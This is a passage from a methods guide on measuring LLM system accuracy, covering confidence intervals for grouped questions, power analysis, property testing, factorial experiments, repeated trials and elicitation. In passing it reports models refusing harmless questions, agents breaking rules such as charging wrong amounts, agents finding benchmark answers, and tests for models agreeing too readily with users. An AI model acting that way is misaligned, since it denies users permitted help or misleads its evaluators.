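3. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is √(0.93 × 0.07 / 210) = 0.0176.
4. The margin is 1.96 × 0.0176 = 0.0345, and the interval runs from about 89.6% to 96.4%.

This last step uses the textbook normal interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The Wilson formula gives a lower interval but leads to the same conclusion.

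| Method | 95% interval | Entirely above 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, independent questions | 86.2% to 99.8% | No |
| Normal, independent questions | 90.5% to 95.5% | Yes |
| Wilson, independent questions | 90.1% to 95.1% | Yes |
| Normal, 40 topics of ten | 89.6% to 96.4% | No |
| Wilson, 40 topics of ten | 88.7% to 95.7% | No |

The assistant's answers are the same in every row. The verdict changes because 400 grouped questions contain about as much information as 210 independent ones, which isn't enough to rule out an accuracy slightly below 90%. The company shouldn't conclude that the assistant has failed, since most of the range is above 90%. The Wilson verdict holds only with an effective sample of at least 385, so even a correlation of 0.005 would have reversed it.

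Hoeffding's inequality also requires independent observations. To apply it validly here, the tester would have to treat the 40 topic averages as those observations, and the margin would grow from 7 points to 21.

Adding more questions on the same topics helps little. If a larger sample also scored 93%, the tester could get the Wilson limit above 90% with 730 questions spread over 73 topics. With only the original 40 topics, the tester would need about 8,700 questions, because any number of questions on 40 topics is worth at most 40 / 0.1 = 400 independent ones.

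The correlation within groups varies between benchmarks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors for Anthropic models with and without allowing for grouping. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it made the standard error only 10% larger. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) reports game-playing trials repeated under the same conditions. Intervals calculated by resampling whole groups of trials were a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals.

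In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested whether the design effect predicts real variation in scores. One of the benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic, contains many variants of each school mathematics problem, made by filling in a template. For one small model, the correlation between variants from the same template was 0.74. A score from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when they all came from ten templates. In the second case, 95% intervals that ignored the grouping contained the target only 51% of the time. For programming tasks from the same code repository, the correlation was typically about 0.04.

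The company therefore has to estimate ρ from its own data. Qiu found that results from other systems on the same benchmark can be used for planning, so the scores of an earlier version of the assistant would be a good starting point. If there are no earlier results, Qiu recommends a pilot with several questions from each of at least 15 sources.

The estimate of variation between groups is also less reliable when there are few groups. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found in simulations that grouped data need a second adjustment, a multiplier larger than 1.96. For 40 topics the multiplier is about 2.02, which widens the normal interval slightly, to between 89.4% and 96.6%. For only five topics it would be 2.78.

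### Hypothesis tests and planning

A hypothesis test measures how surprising the data would be if a claim were false. TEL'M recommends tests when the evaluator already has a specific hypothesis, for example, that a model is more accurate than an existing system whose accuracy is known.

The company's tester would start from the null hypothesis that the assistant's accuracy is only 90%. On 400 independent questions, such an assistant would get 360 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 6. The actual result, 372, is two standard deviations higher. An assistant with 90% accuracy would do that well only about 2% of the time, so the tester would reject the null hypothesis at the conventional 5% level. If the questions are instead grouped into 40 topics of ten, the standard deviation rises to 8.3, and 372 is only 1.45 standard deviations above 360. An assistant with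 90% accuracy would do that well about 7% of the time, so the tester couldn't reject the null hypothesis.

The test and the Wilson interval agree because they use the same calculation. The interval contains the accuracies that a two-sided test would not reject. The interval is usually more informative to report, because the company can see from "89% to 96%" how much better or worse the assistant might be, which it can't see from "not significant". The 2% is the probability of such a high score if the assistant's accuracy is 90%, but people tend to misread it as the probability that the accuracy is 90% or lower.

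Tests are most useful for planning, because they show how often a sample of a given size would support a true claim. This is the test's power. Even if the assistant's true accuracy were exactly 93%, a new sample of 400 independent questions would reach 372 correct answers only slightly more than half the time. For an 80% chance of success, the usual formula is

N = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

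where p₀ is the required accuracy, p₁ is the accuracy the tester expects, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For 90% and 93%, this gives 716 independent questions, or about 1,360 in topics of ten with a correlation of 0.1. If the tester expected 96% instead, about 160 independent questions would do. The distance between the true accuracy and the requirement matters enormously, and the company can change it by improving the assistant before the test.

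Comparing two systems on the same questions requires a different formula. Miller gives one and calculates that, under plausible assumptions, detecting a three-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions.

### The dispute over normal approximations

Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, recommends the normal interval as standard practice. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed, or bell-shaped. The method is easy to explain, works with partial credit, and extends to grouped questions. Miller considers the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, usually unnecessary.

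Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) reply in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that benchmarks are getting smaller as tasks become more specialised and expensive to write. A mathematics competition, for example, may supply only 15 problems. The normal interval fails most obviously when scores are near 0% or 100%. If the assistant answers all 20 questions from agency staff correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 correct answers can't show that the assistant never makes mistakes. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

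To see how serious the problem is in general, they simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from the range between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets for each accuracy and sample size, and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the normal method's 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also fell short. The Wilson interval performed well, as did a simple Bayesian interval, calculated by assuming every accuracy is equally likely and then updating on the results. For the assistant's 372 out of 400, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals have almost identical limits.

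Coverage of 92.5% instead of 95% is a minor shortfall, although Bowyer and colleagues call it "fairly catastrophic". The normal method does worse with fewer questions. Anglin also found it among the least accurate methods in simulations with 10 to 250 observations, and gives an example with 30 observations and a score of 88%. The normal interval runs from 76.3% to 99.6%, so an evaluator who used it could believe that the system might be almost perfect. The Wilson interval runs from 71.9% to 95.5%.

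The two sides disagree less than their titles imply. Miller says the theorem applies to tests with many questions and suggests at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues accept normal intervals for benchmarks with thousands of questions but decline to name a cutoff, because it would depend on the circumstances. For one system scored right or wrong on independent questions, there is little reason to prefer the normal interval, whatever the benchmark's size, since standard software computes the Wilson interval just as easily.

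With the assistant's 400 questions, the two methods differ by 0.4 points, and they would reach different verdicts only if exactly 371 answers were correct. With 4,000 questions, the difference shrinks to 0.04 points. Accounting for the grouping of questions by topic moved the lower Wilson limit by 1.4 points, so grouping matters more than the choice of formula.

Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's adjusted standard errors also give intervals that are too narrow when there are few grouped questions. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly had the right coverage at every sample size. But they generated the data from that same model, which gave it an advantage it might not have on real questions. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, agrees that the bootstrap is unreliable below 100 items, but reports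 that a Bayesian method for comparing two systems on the same questions deteriorates beyond about 125.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

All of these intervals describe a system's performance on questions beyond the ones in the test. Sometimes an evaluator only wants to know how well the system does on the test itself. AI 800-3, NIST's report on statistical models, defines benchmark accuracy as a system's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

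Suppose the policy assistant always gives the same answer to a given question. Its benchmark accuracy on the 400 questions is then exactly 93%, because running the test again would produce the same score. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, since other questions might be easier or harder. If the assistant's answers vary between runs, that variation makes benchmark accuracy uncertain too. Repeated trials can reduce the uncertainty from varying answers as far as the budget allows, but only new questions can reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

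The distinction also determines how to treat the 40 topics. If they are a sample from hundreds, the wider intervals apply. But if the approved documents contain only 40 topics and the tester has covered all of them in the right proportions, variation between topics adds no uncertainty, because there are no other topics to generalise to. The effective sample is then about 444, the lower Wilson limit is 90.2%, and the company can claim that the assistant meets the requirement. Qiu saw a similar effect with programming tasks. Drawing 40 tasks from eight of ten eligible repositories gave slightly more stable scores than drawing 40 at random, because almost every repository was in the sample.

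NIST researchers compared three methods of estimating accuracy, using simulated data and the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). The agency summarizes the methods and findings in *New Report*.

The simplest method averages the scores and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions to get a standard error. The resulting intervals are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because they include uncertainty about the choice of questions. For the assistant that never varies, this method would give a margin of 2.5 points even though its benchmark accuracy is known exactly. The second method runs several trials per question to separate variation between questions from variation between trials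 of the same question. Its intervals are valid for either quantity and narrower than those from the simplest method.

The third method, a generalized linear mixed model, describes how each result might have come about. A simple version is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = ability − difficulty,

where p is the chance that a particular system answers a particular question correctly. Each system has its own ability, and the difficulties of the questions follow a bell curve whose width the analyst estimates from the results. A system with an ability of 2.6 has a 93% chance on a question of difficulty 0, but only a 65% chance on one of difficulty 2. To estimate generalized accuracy, the analyst averages these chances over the whole curve of difficulties, including questions that aren't in the benchmark.

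On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model produced accuracy estimates similar to those of the other methods, and its intervals for generalized accuracy were the narrowest. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The results are enough to rank such a pair on GPQA-Diamond, but they give no good basis for choosing between the two models for other science questions.

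The statistical model also estimates how hard each question is. Chemistry questions were particularly difficult for the 22 language models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. The contrast between table problems and logic problems described earlier came from the same analysis, which separates variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. A company looking for mistakes in its answer key could start with the questions that every version of its assistant gets wrong.

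The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. If a benchmark contains mostly easy questions and a few nearly impossible ones, a single bell curve describes the difficulties badly, and the intervals may be wrong. NIST notes that analysts can check some of these assumptions against the data. They can't check whether the questions represent the population of interest. No one drew GPQA-Diamond at random from a list of all similar science questions, so its "generalized accuracy" refers to a population that exists only in theory. This is less of a problem for the company, which sampled its questions from those that employees asked.

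### Property testing

Intervals and hypothesis tests work well for averages. For some of TEL'M's compound properties, such as consistency between different wordings, it can be hard to work out how a suitable statistic varies between samples. In these cases, Cybenko and colleagues suggest property testing, a method from theoretical computer science.

It relies on a notion of distance. As before, let Fₚ be the set of functions that have property P, and D the distribution of inputs. A model L is ε-far from the property if

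min over h in Fₚ of Pr[h(x) ≠ L(x)] ≥ ε, for x drawn from D.

In words, even the closest function that has the property gives a different response on at least a fraction ε of inputs, so someone would have to change at least that share of the model's responses to give it the property. A property tester is an algorithm that examines a sample of responses and accepts or rejects the model, with two guarantees:

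- If the model has the property, the algorithm accepts it with probability at least 2/3.
- If the model is ε-far from the property, the algorithm rejects it with probability at least 2/3.

Two-thirds is a low standard, but repetition raises it. The majority verdict of nine independent runs is right at least 85% of the time.

Suppose the property is that the policy assistant gives the same entitlement for the formal and casual versions of every question. Assume also that both versions are equally common and that the assistant's answers don't vary between trials. Changing one answer is enough to fix a pair that disagrees, so an assistant that is 0.05-far from the property must disagree on at least 10% of pairs. The algorithm draws 11 pairs and accepts the assistant if the answers in each pair agree, which it can check without knowing the correct answers. It always accepts a perfectly consistent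 assistant. It accepts a 0.05-far assistant with probability at most 0.9¹¹, or 31%, and so rejects one at least 69% of the time, which satisfies both guarantees.

An assistant whose answers disagree on 3% of pairs lacks the property but, at a distance of 0.015, is not 0.05-far from it. Neither guarantee covers this case, and the algorithm will accept the assistant about 72% of the time. Cybenko and colleagues warn that such in-between models may make up a large part of all possible models. They are probably the normal case for language-model systems, since hardly any system is perfectly consistent. A smaller ε narrows the gap, but the same algorithm needs 55 pairs for ε = 0.01 and is still sure to accept only a perfect system. A company would usually learn more from an estimate of the share of pairs that disagree.

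### TEL'M's parity study

Cybenko and colleagues take this more informative approach in their parity example, the even-or-odd task with strings of 0s and 1s. They estimate a minimum distance from monotonic accuracy, meaning accuracy that never rises as strings get longer, rather than just accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

They tested their two-layer transformers on random strings and analysed the results for the 38 lengths from 8 to 45. The smaller tests used about 1,163 strings of each length and the larger ones about 11,628. For each length they calculated a Hoeffding interval at 99.9% confidence, with a margin of 0.057 in the smaller tests and 0.018 in the larger. They chose such high confidence because all 38 intervals need to be right at once, and the chance of that is 0.999³⁸, or about 96%.

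The next step is to find out whether some sequence of accuracies that never rises could fit inside all the intervals. If none can, a linear program, a standard method of minimising a cost under linear constraints, finds the smallest shift of the intervals that would let one fit. With mᵢ for the adjusted accuracy at length i, cᵢ for the shift and αᵢ for the share of strings with that length, the program can be written as

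minimise Σ αᵢcᵢ, subject to mᵢ ≥ mᵢ₊₁, cᵢ ≥ 0 and each mᵢ lying within cᵢ of its interval.

Suppose a model scores 90%, 60% and 80% on three equally common lengths. With a margin of 5.7 points, the second interval ends at 65.7% and the third begins at 74.3%. Closing that gap takes a shift of 8.6 points at one length, so the minimum distance is 2.9% of responses overall. If a larger test gives the same scores with a margin of 1.8 points, the gap grows to 16.4 points and the minimum distance to 5.5%, which makes the rise from 60% to 80% harder to dismiss.

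This version follows TEL'M's appendix. The program in the main text requires every adjusted accuracy to stay inside its original interval, so it has no solution in cases like this one and gives no distance.

| Training strings | Strings tested per length | Margin | Minimum distance from monotonic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 45 digits | 1,163 | ±0.057 | 0 |
| 8 to 45 digits | 11,628 | ±0.018 | 0 |
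| 8 to 15 digits | 1,163 | ±0.057 | 0.0254 |
| 8 to 15 digits | 11,628 | ±0.018 | 0.0368 |

The zeros are compatible with monotonic accuracy but don't establish that the models have it. The zero from the larger test is stronger evidence because its intervals are narrow enough that only a fairly small violation could go unnoticed. For training on short strings, the larger test gives a higher minimum than the smaller one, probably because of the narrower intervals, as in the three-length example. However, Cybenko and colleagues describe training four models and report four results, so the two tests may have used different models, in which case differences between the models could also have contributed.

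A model's accuracy can be monotonic without being good. A model that guessed at random on every string would be right half the time at every length, so its accuracy would be perfectly monotonic.

The study shows that a team can carry out TEL'M's steps from task to report, and that the method can distinguish models with different training. Parity is unusually easy to test. Cybenko and colleagues could generate as many independent strings as they wanted from a distribution they chose, check every answer with a line of code, and measure difficulty by counting digits. The models gave the same answer every time, and testing took less than ten minutes on a laptop. The results don't show how accurately a large language model would answer questions about leave.

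The policy assistant has none of these advantages. A personnel officer who took ten minutes to check each answer would need more than 8,000 hours for even the smaller parity test's 50,000 strings. The company also has no obvious equivalent of string length. It might group its 400 questions by the number of passages each requires, with about 133 questions in each of three groups. At the confidence level of the parity study, each group's accuracy would have a margin of 17 points. The assistant would have to score about 34 points higher on a harder group than on an easier one before the linear program detected any violation.

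## Designing the experiment

The policy assistant answered 93% of the 400 sampled questions correctly, but that score doesn't explain the 28 wrong answers. Perhaps employees worded those questions carelessly, the search component returned too much text, or the model didn't reason for long enough. If warehouse workers write more casually than office staff, and their union agreement is longer than the salaried policy, casual wording and long documents will tend to occur together, and the sample can't show which one caused the errors. Another 4,000 questions of the same kind would measure the error rate more precisely but wouldn't identify the cause. To find it, a tester has to change the conditions deliberately and compare the results.

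### Factors, levels and controls

*Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) defines a factor as a variable that may affect the outcome of an experiment, and its levels as the values it takes. For example, reasoning effort, or how much a model reasons before it answers, might have the levels "low" and "high". Testers vary some factors systematically and hold others constant. They can still record factors they can't control, such as how tired an employee is.

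A control is whatever the tester keeps the same, or adds for comparison, so that only the factor of interest can explain a difference. If the assistant does worse with a 40-page document than with a single passage, the cause may be the length, or the extra pages may contain rules that contradict the passage. The tester can separate these explanations by padding the passage with irrelevant text. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) did this by putting 64,000 tokens (fragments of text) from Shakespeare's plays, which a model should easily recognise as irrelevant, in front of each problem.

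Testers also need to control for time. If they run every low-effort trial on Monday and every high-effort trial on Friday, and the provider changes the model on Wednesday, the change will look like an effect of effort. The prompt experiment in *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) used eight batches, each containing every combination of prompt features, so a change between batches would affect all the combinations alike.

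### A factorial design for the policy assistant

In a factorial design, the tester tries every combination of the levels. The company chooses three factors with two levels each:

- **Wording:** the employee's question is formal or casual.
- **Document length:** the model receives the relevant passage alone or the whole 40-page policy.
- **Reasoning effort:** low or high.

This makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The tester asks the assistant the same 100 questions under each combination, which gives 800 answers. Suppose the results are as follows.

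| Wording | Document | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Short | 94% | 95% |
| Formal | Long | 92% | 94% |
| Casual | Short | 93% | 94% |
| Casual | Long | 74% | 92% |

A tester who changed one factor at a time would start from formal wording, a short document and low effort, then try each alternative separately. Casual wording would lower accuracy by one point, a long document would lower it by two, and high effort would raise it by one. The tester would miss that on casual questions about long documents, the assistant gets only 74% right at low effort but 92% at high effort. Such questions may be the most common kind in real use, yet the company might reasonably conclude from the tests that employees can write as they like and that high effort isn't worth paying for.

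An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. At low effort, a long document lowers the score by 2 points with formal wording and by 19 with casual wording, so the interaction is 17 points. With 100 questions per combination, its 95% margin of error is about 12 points if the answers are independent, so the interaction is unlikely to be due to chance. At high effort, it almost disappears. The differences of one or two points elsewhere in the table are far too small to interpret.

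The factorial design also uses the answers more efficiently. Every answer counts towards the estimates for all three factors, so each estimate compares 400 answers with 400. Changing one factor at a time requires only four combinations, but splitting 800 answers among them means each estimate compares only 200 with 200. The tester would need 1,600 answers to match the factorial design's precision, and still could not detect the interaction.

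Interactions also occur in real systems. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports experiments on five models that varied the format of the prompt, the number of instructions and the amount of context. With 160 instructions, their placement helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth, so an average over the five might have suggested that placement hardly matters. The same problem can affect comparisons between systems. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), analysts can divide up the variation in scores to check whether one agent is better overall or only on some of the tasks.

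### Covering all pairs

Factorial designs quickly become large. Four factors with three levels each make 81 combinations, and ten factors with two levels each make 1,024. Software testers have the same problem with settings, and one of their solutions is combinatorial testing. The most common form, pairwise testing, uses a small set of runs that includes every combination of values for any two settings.

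Suppose the company wants to know whether the assistant's citation links open properly. The company uses three file types, three browsers, three kinds of employee account and three interface languages. Testing every combination would take 81 runs, but nine well-chosen runs cover every pair of settings. If links to spreadsheets fail in one browser, at least one of the nine runs will reveal it.

A pairwise design is enough when each run gives a clear pass or fail, the aim is to find faults rather than measure effects, and any fault needs at most two particular settings to trigger it. The citation links probably meet these conditions. The assistant's answers don't, as the table of eight combinations shows. Four of them are enough to cover every pair:

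- formal, short document, high effort (95%)
- formal, long document, low effort (92%)
- casual, short document, low effort (93%)
- casual, long document, high effort (92%)

The tester sees nothing wrong, because the failure occurs only when three settings are combined, and the four combinations tested don't include that one. The other four combinations also cover every pair, and they score 94%, 94%, 94% and 74%. A tester who ran those instead would see the failure but misread it. Casual wording, long documents and low effort would each appear to lower the score by 10 points, although none of them does much harm without the other two.

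The assistant may also get a single question wrong by chance, whereas a broken link fails every time, so each combination needs many questions. A company with many factors could still use a pairwise design as a first screen, then test every combination of the three or four factors that seem to matter.

### Choosing the factors

O'Brien, a former chief evaluator at the US Army Evaluation Center, wrote the survey to help defence testers decide which factors to vary. It groups these factors into five categories and assumes a system that answers from a fixed set of documents, as the policy assistant does.

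| Category | Examples of factors |
|---|---|
| End-users | Experience, time pressure, typing errors, jargon, mistaken assumptions |
| Tasks | Number of steps, kind of thinking required |
| Documents | File type, scan quality, tables, footnotes, obsolete or contradictory versions |
| System | Model version, filters, software around the model |
| Answers | Number of documents to combine, whether the right reply is "no" or "I don't know" |

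Much of the survey's practical value is in its suggestions for test items. To measure the effect of typing errors, a tester writes each question twice, with and without the error, and compares the answers. To test whether a model agrees with users too readily, the tester includes enough questions that contain a false claim or whose correct answer is "no". O'Brien also suggests asking about topics that no document covers and planting distractors among the documents, such as an obsolete policy. For the policy assistant, this could be last year's leave policy.

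O'Brien sets two conditions for trials that testers score as right or wrong. Trials must be independent, so earlier questions mustn't remain in the model's memory during later ones. They must also be interchangeable, so testers should keep conditions comparable across trials. The second requirement matters most for finding causes. A company that only wants to measure overall accuracy can mix easy and hard questions, provided it draws them at random from real use.

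O'Brien claims in the survey's subtitle to list the factors "that matter most" but reports no experiment that ranks them. The list is a reasonable place to look for factors, but the company has to run its own tests to find which ones affect its assistant. The "answers" category also mixes factors with results. The tester can control how many documents a correct answer draws on by choosing the questions, but can only measure whether the assistant's answer is correct or consistent.

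O'Brien warns that even a simple system has far more factors than anyone can test. Chandrasekaran, Mayer, Frase and colleagues (2025), in *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition*, suggest starting from the circumstances of the purchase. They describe three cases, which differ in how much the testers can see and how often they can test:

- A department builds its own model to find names and relationships in financial records. Its testers see everything and can test continuously.
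- A department adapts another organisation's model to fill in internal forms. They see only the material used for the adaptation and can test periodically.
- An agency buys small drones that search disaster sites and take commands by text message. They can't see inside the model and have one acceptance test before a large purchase.

The drone buyers need the most carefully designed experiment, because they can't study a factor later if they leave it out. Their operators will mostly dictate the messages, so the important factors include transcription errors, dialect and jargon. The buyers also need to know whether the drone rejects an order to fly through debris. The department that tests continuously can start with a rough experiment, since it can follow up on anything surprising.

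Chandrasekaran and colleagues divide what to test into capabilities (understanding, reasoning and generation) and quality attributes such as reliability, robustness and privacy. They surveyed current practice and found no standard way to measure whether a set of tests is adequate, and much less work on whole systems than on models alone. Combinatorial testing offers a partial measure of adequacy, because a tester can report what share of all pairs of settings the tests covered. This measure leaves out any factor the tester did not list.

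### Repeated trials

A tester can also learn something by repeating the same test without changes. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of completing a task on each attempt, independently. The chance that it succeeds all five times in five attempts (pass^5) is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The chance that it succeeds at least once (pass@5) is 1 − 0.3⁵, or about 99.8%. A programmer who can check five suggestions and keep the best one cares about pass@5, while an employee who asks once and acts on the answer needs a system with a high pass^5.

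A system that always completes the same seven tasks in ten and always fails the other three would score 70% on both measures, so repeating the trials can show whether failures are occasional or permanent.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) builds a study around this distinction. Princeton University's comments to NIST drew on an early version, which covered 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model worked as an agent, taking several steps and using tools. The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They ran each task five times and calculated twelve metrics.

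| Dimension | Metrics | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, choice of actions, order of actions, resources used | Repeat each task five times |
| Robustness | Resistance to tool faults, changed data formats and rewording | Trigger faults in 20% of tool calls, change the formats, write five paraphrases of each task |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Ask the agent afterwards how confident it is |
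| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of violations | Have a language model examine the record of each task |

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The Brier score combines the two.

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. The early version used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task without a unanimous result. *New Paper*, a summary of that version by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported outcome consistency scores from 0.30 to 0.75. The corrected scores on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* range from 0.55 to 0.87, although the team had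 also added newer models and stopped agents from finding some of the answers.

The agents handled technical faults better than rewording. Eight of the 15 lost no accuracy when tools failed, but all 15 lost some when the researchers paraphrased the task, keeping 76% to 96% of their original accuracy. Discrimination was weak, at 0.54 to 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. The newest models also broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

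A consistent agent can still perform badly. The least accurate agent completed only 17% of tasks, but it failed so regularly that it scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the others.

In the final version, as in the early one, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much less than accuracy. Across the 15 agents, their overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. The difference looks smaller when measured by how far agents fall short of a perfect score. The most reliable agent's shortfall is 58% smaller than the least reliable agent's, and the most accurate agent makes 76% fewer errors than the least accurate.

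The study has other limits. With only 26 tasks, the margin of error for accuracy on τ-bench could be as wide as 19 points. Temperature was set to zero where the models allowed it, which may make them look more consistent than they are in normal use. The robustness tests compared faults, new formats and paraphrases separately with the undisturbed task, so they can't show whether an agent that copes with a tool fault and with a casual request would cope with both at once.

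Repeating questions can also make the accuracy estimate less precise when the number of graded answers is fixed. Suppose the company can grade 400 answers, accuracy is 90%, and half the variance in scores comes from differences between questions. Asking 400 questions once each gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Asking 80 questions five times each raises it to 2.6 points, because the sample contains fewer different questions. A sensible compromise is to ask most questions once and repeat a random selection.

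### When easy questions must succeed every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested newer models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The benchmark has 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The Google researchers asked 18 models every question six times. They then estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in all.

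The chance that a model would succeed on all of four attempts was estimated from six attempts by counting combinations. If a model is right five times out of six, there are 15 ways to choose four of the attempts, and five of those leave out the wrong answer. The estimate is therefore 5/15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but that method overestimates on average when there are only a few attempts.

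The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 attempts had to succeed. Small differences between models also grew. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 had to succeed, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

The drop has more than one cause. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try. If its errors were spread randomly, it would score about 70% on 16 attempts. It scored 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in particular questions. Asking it the same question four times barely lowered its score, since it got 97.5% of questions right on all four attempts. Nearly all of its drop came from requiring four different questions to be right. Averaged over the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong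 and half from variation between attempts.

A model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the others in its family. This suggests that if the policy assistant answers one version of a question correctly, that is limited evidence that it will answer the next version correctly, even when a personnel officer would consider the two equally easy.

These scores don't show how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had already got it wrong. People working with pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, after the researchers had removed those that fewer than three in four people could solve. The researchers didn't ask anyone the same question repeatedly, so the benchmark has no human figure to compare with the 86%.

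### Elicitation and separate sets of questions

Before the main experiment, testers usually adjust the prompts and settings to bring out what the system can do, a step called elicitation. Without it, a low score may mean only that the instructions were unclear. If the assistant keeps stating leave in hours when the officers expect days, one extra sentence in the prompt may correct dozens of answers.

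But a score on the questions used for tuning will overstate the system's accuracy, as with Liang's acceptance tests. If 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 90% and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will get about 95% on 100 questions by luck.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls reusing questions in this way one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three sets with no overlap:

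- an exploratory set of two to five questions, for reading the answers by hand and spotting obvious problems
- a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the questions, for comparing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20% to 30%, for the final result only

Testers mustn't look at the evaluation set while they are tuning. They should also record which settings they tried and why they rejected them.

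The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the Network notes that the absolute size of a set usually matters more. If the company reserved a quarter of its 400 questions, it would have 100 for evaluation. A score of 93% on that many questions has a 95% Wilson interval of about 86% to 97%, which is too wide to show that the system meets the 90% requirement. The company would do better to reserve the 716 independent questions from the earlier power calculation and tune on another 100 or 200 than to collect the 2,400 or more that the percentages imply.

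Random splitting can also put near-duplicates in different sets. If the tuning set contains "How much parental leave do I get?" and the evaluation set contains a casual version of the same question, the team has effectively seen the evaluation question. The tester should keep all versions of a question in the same set, and perhaps all questions on a topic.

### Identical conditions or best conditions

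Elicitation makes it harder to compare models fairly. The Network distinguishes between producing answers and scoring them. Every model should always be scored with the same rubric and graders. Whether the prompts and settings should also be the same depends on the purpose of the comparison.

Suppose model A scores 91% and model B 88% with a shared prompt, but after the team tunes a prompt for each, A scores 92% and B 95%. A company that can't maintain separate prompts, perhaps because it switches between models every day, should choose A, while one that will install a single model and tune its prompt should choose B. When prompts are tuned separately, both models should get the same budget, such as 20 revisions each, or the comparison will favor whichever model the team worked on longer.

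Settings with the same name may affect models differently. Kelly and colleagues compared scores at low reasoning effort with scores at each model's highest tested effort. Gemini 4 Neon did about as well at low effort, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra lost between 18 and 20 points on the measure that requires 16 successes. A comparison at "low effort" would therefore favour Gemini 4 Neon. The effect also depends on the type of task. Lowering the effort from high to low reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's score by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 on visual ones. Some conditions can't be made identical. Reasoning models may not let users set the temperature, so Rabanser and colleagues had to leave those models at their providers' defaults.

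If the budget allows, a tester can report comparisons under both shared and tuned settings. Shared settings show how the models differ under the same conditions, and tuned settings show what a customer could get from each model with some work.

### Planning the sample and preregistering the design

A power analysis can also show how many answers the tester needs to detect a factor's effect. Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting that high effort raises accuracy from 90% to 95%. The usual formula gives about 430 answers at each level, or 108 in each of the eight combinations. Detecting a five-point interaction between two factors takes about four times as many answers, roughly 3,450 in total. With 800 answers, the design in the table could detect a very large interaction but would probably miss a modest one.

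These figures assume independent answers. When the same questions appear in every combination, the tester can compare the answers to each question across combinations, which usually reduces the number of questions needed. The company can estimate the reduction by running a small pilot on its tuning questions.

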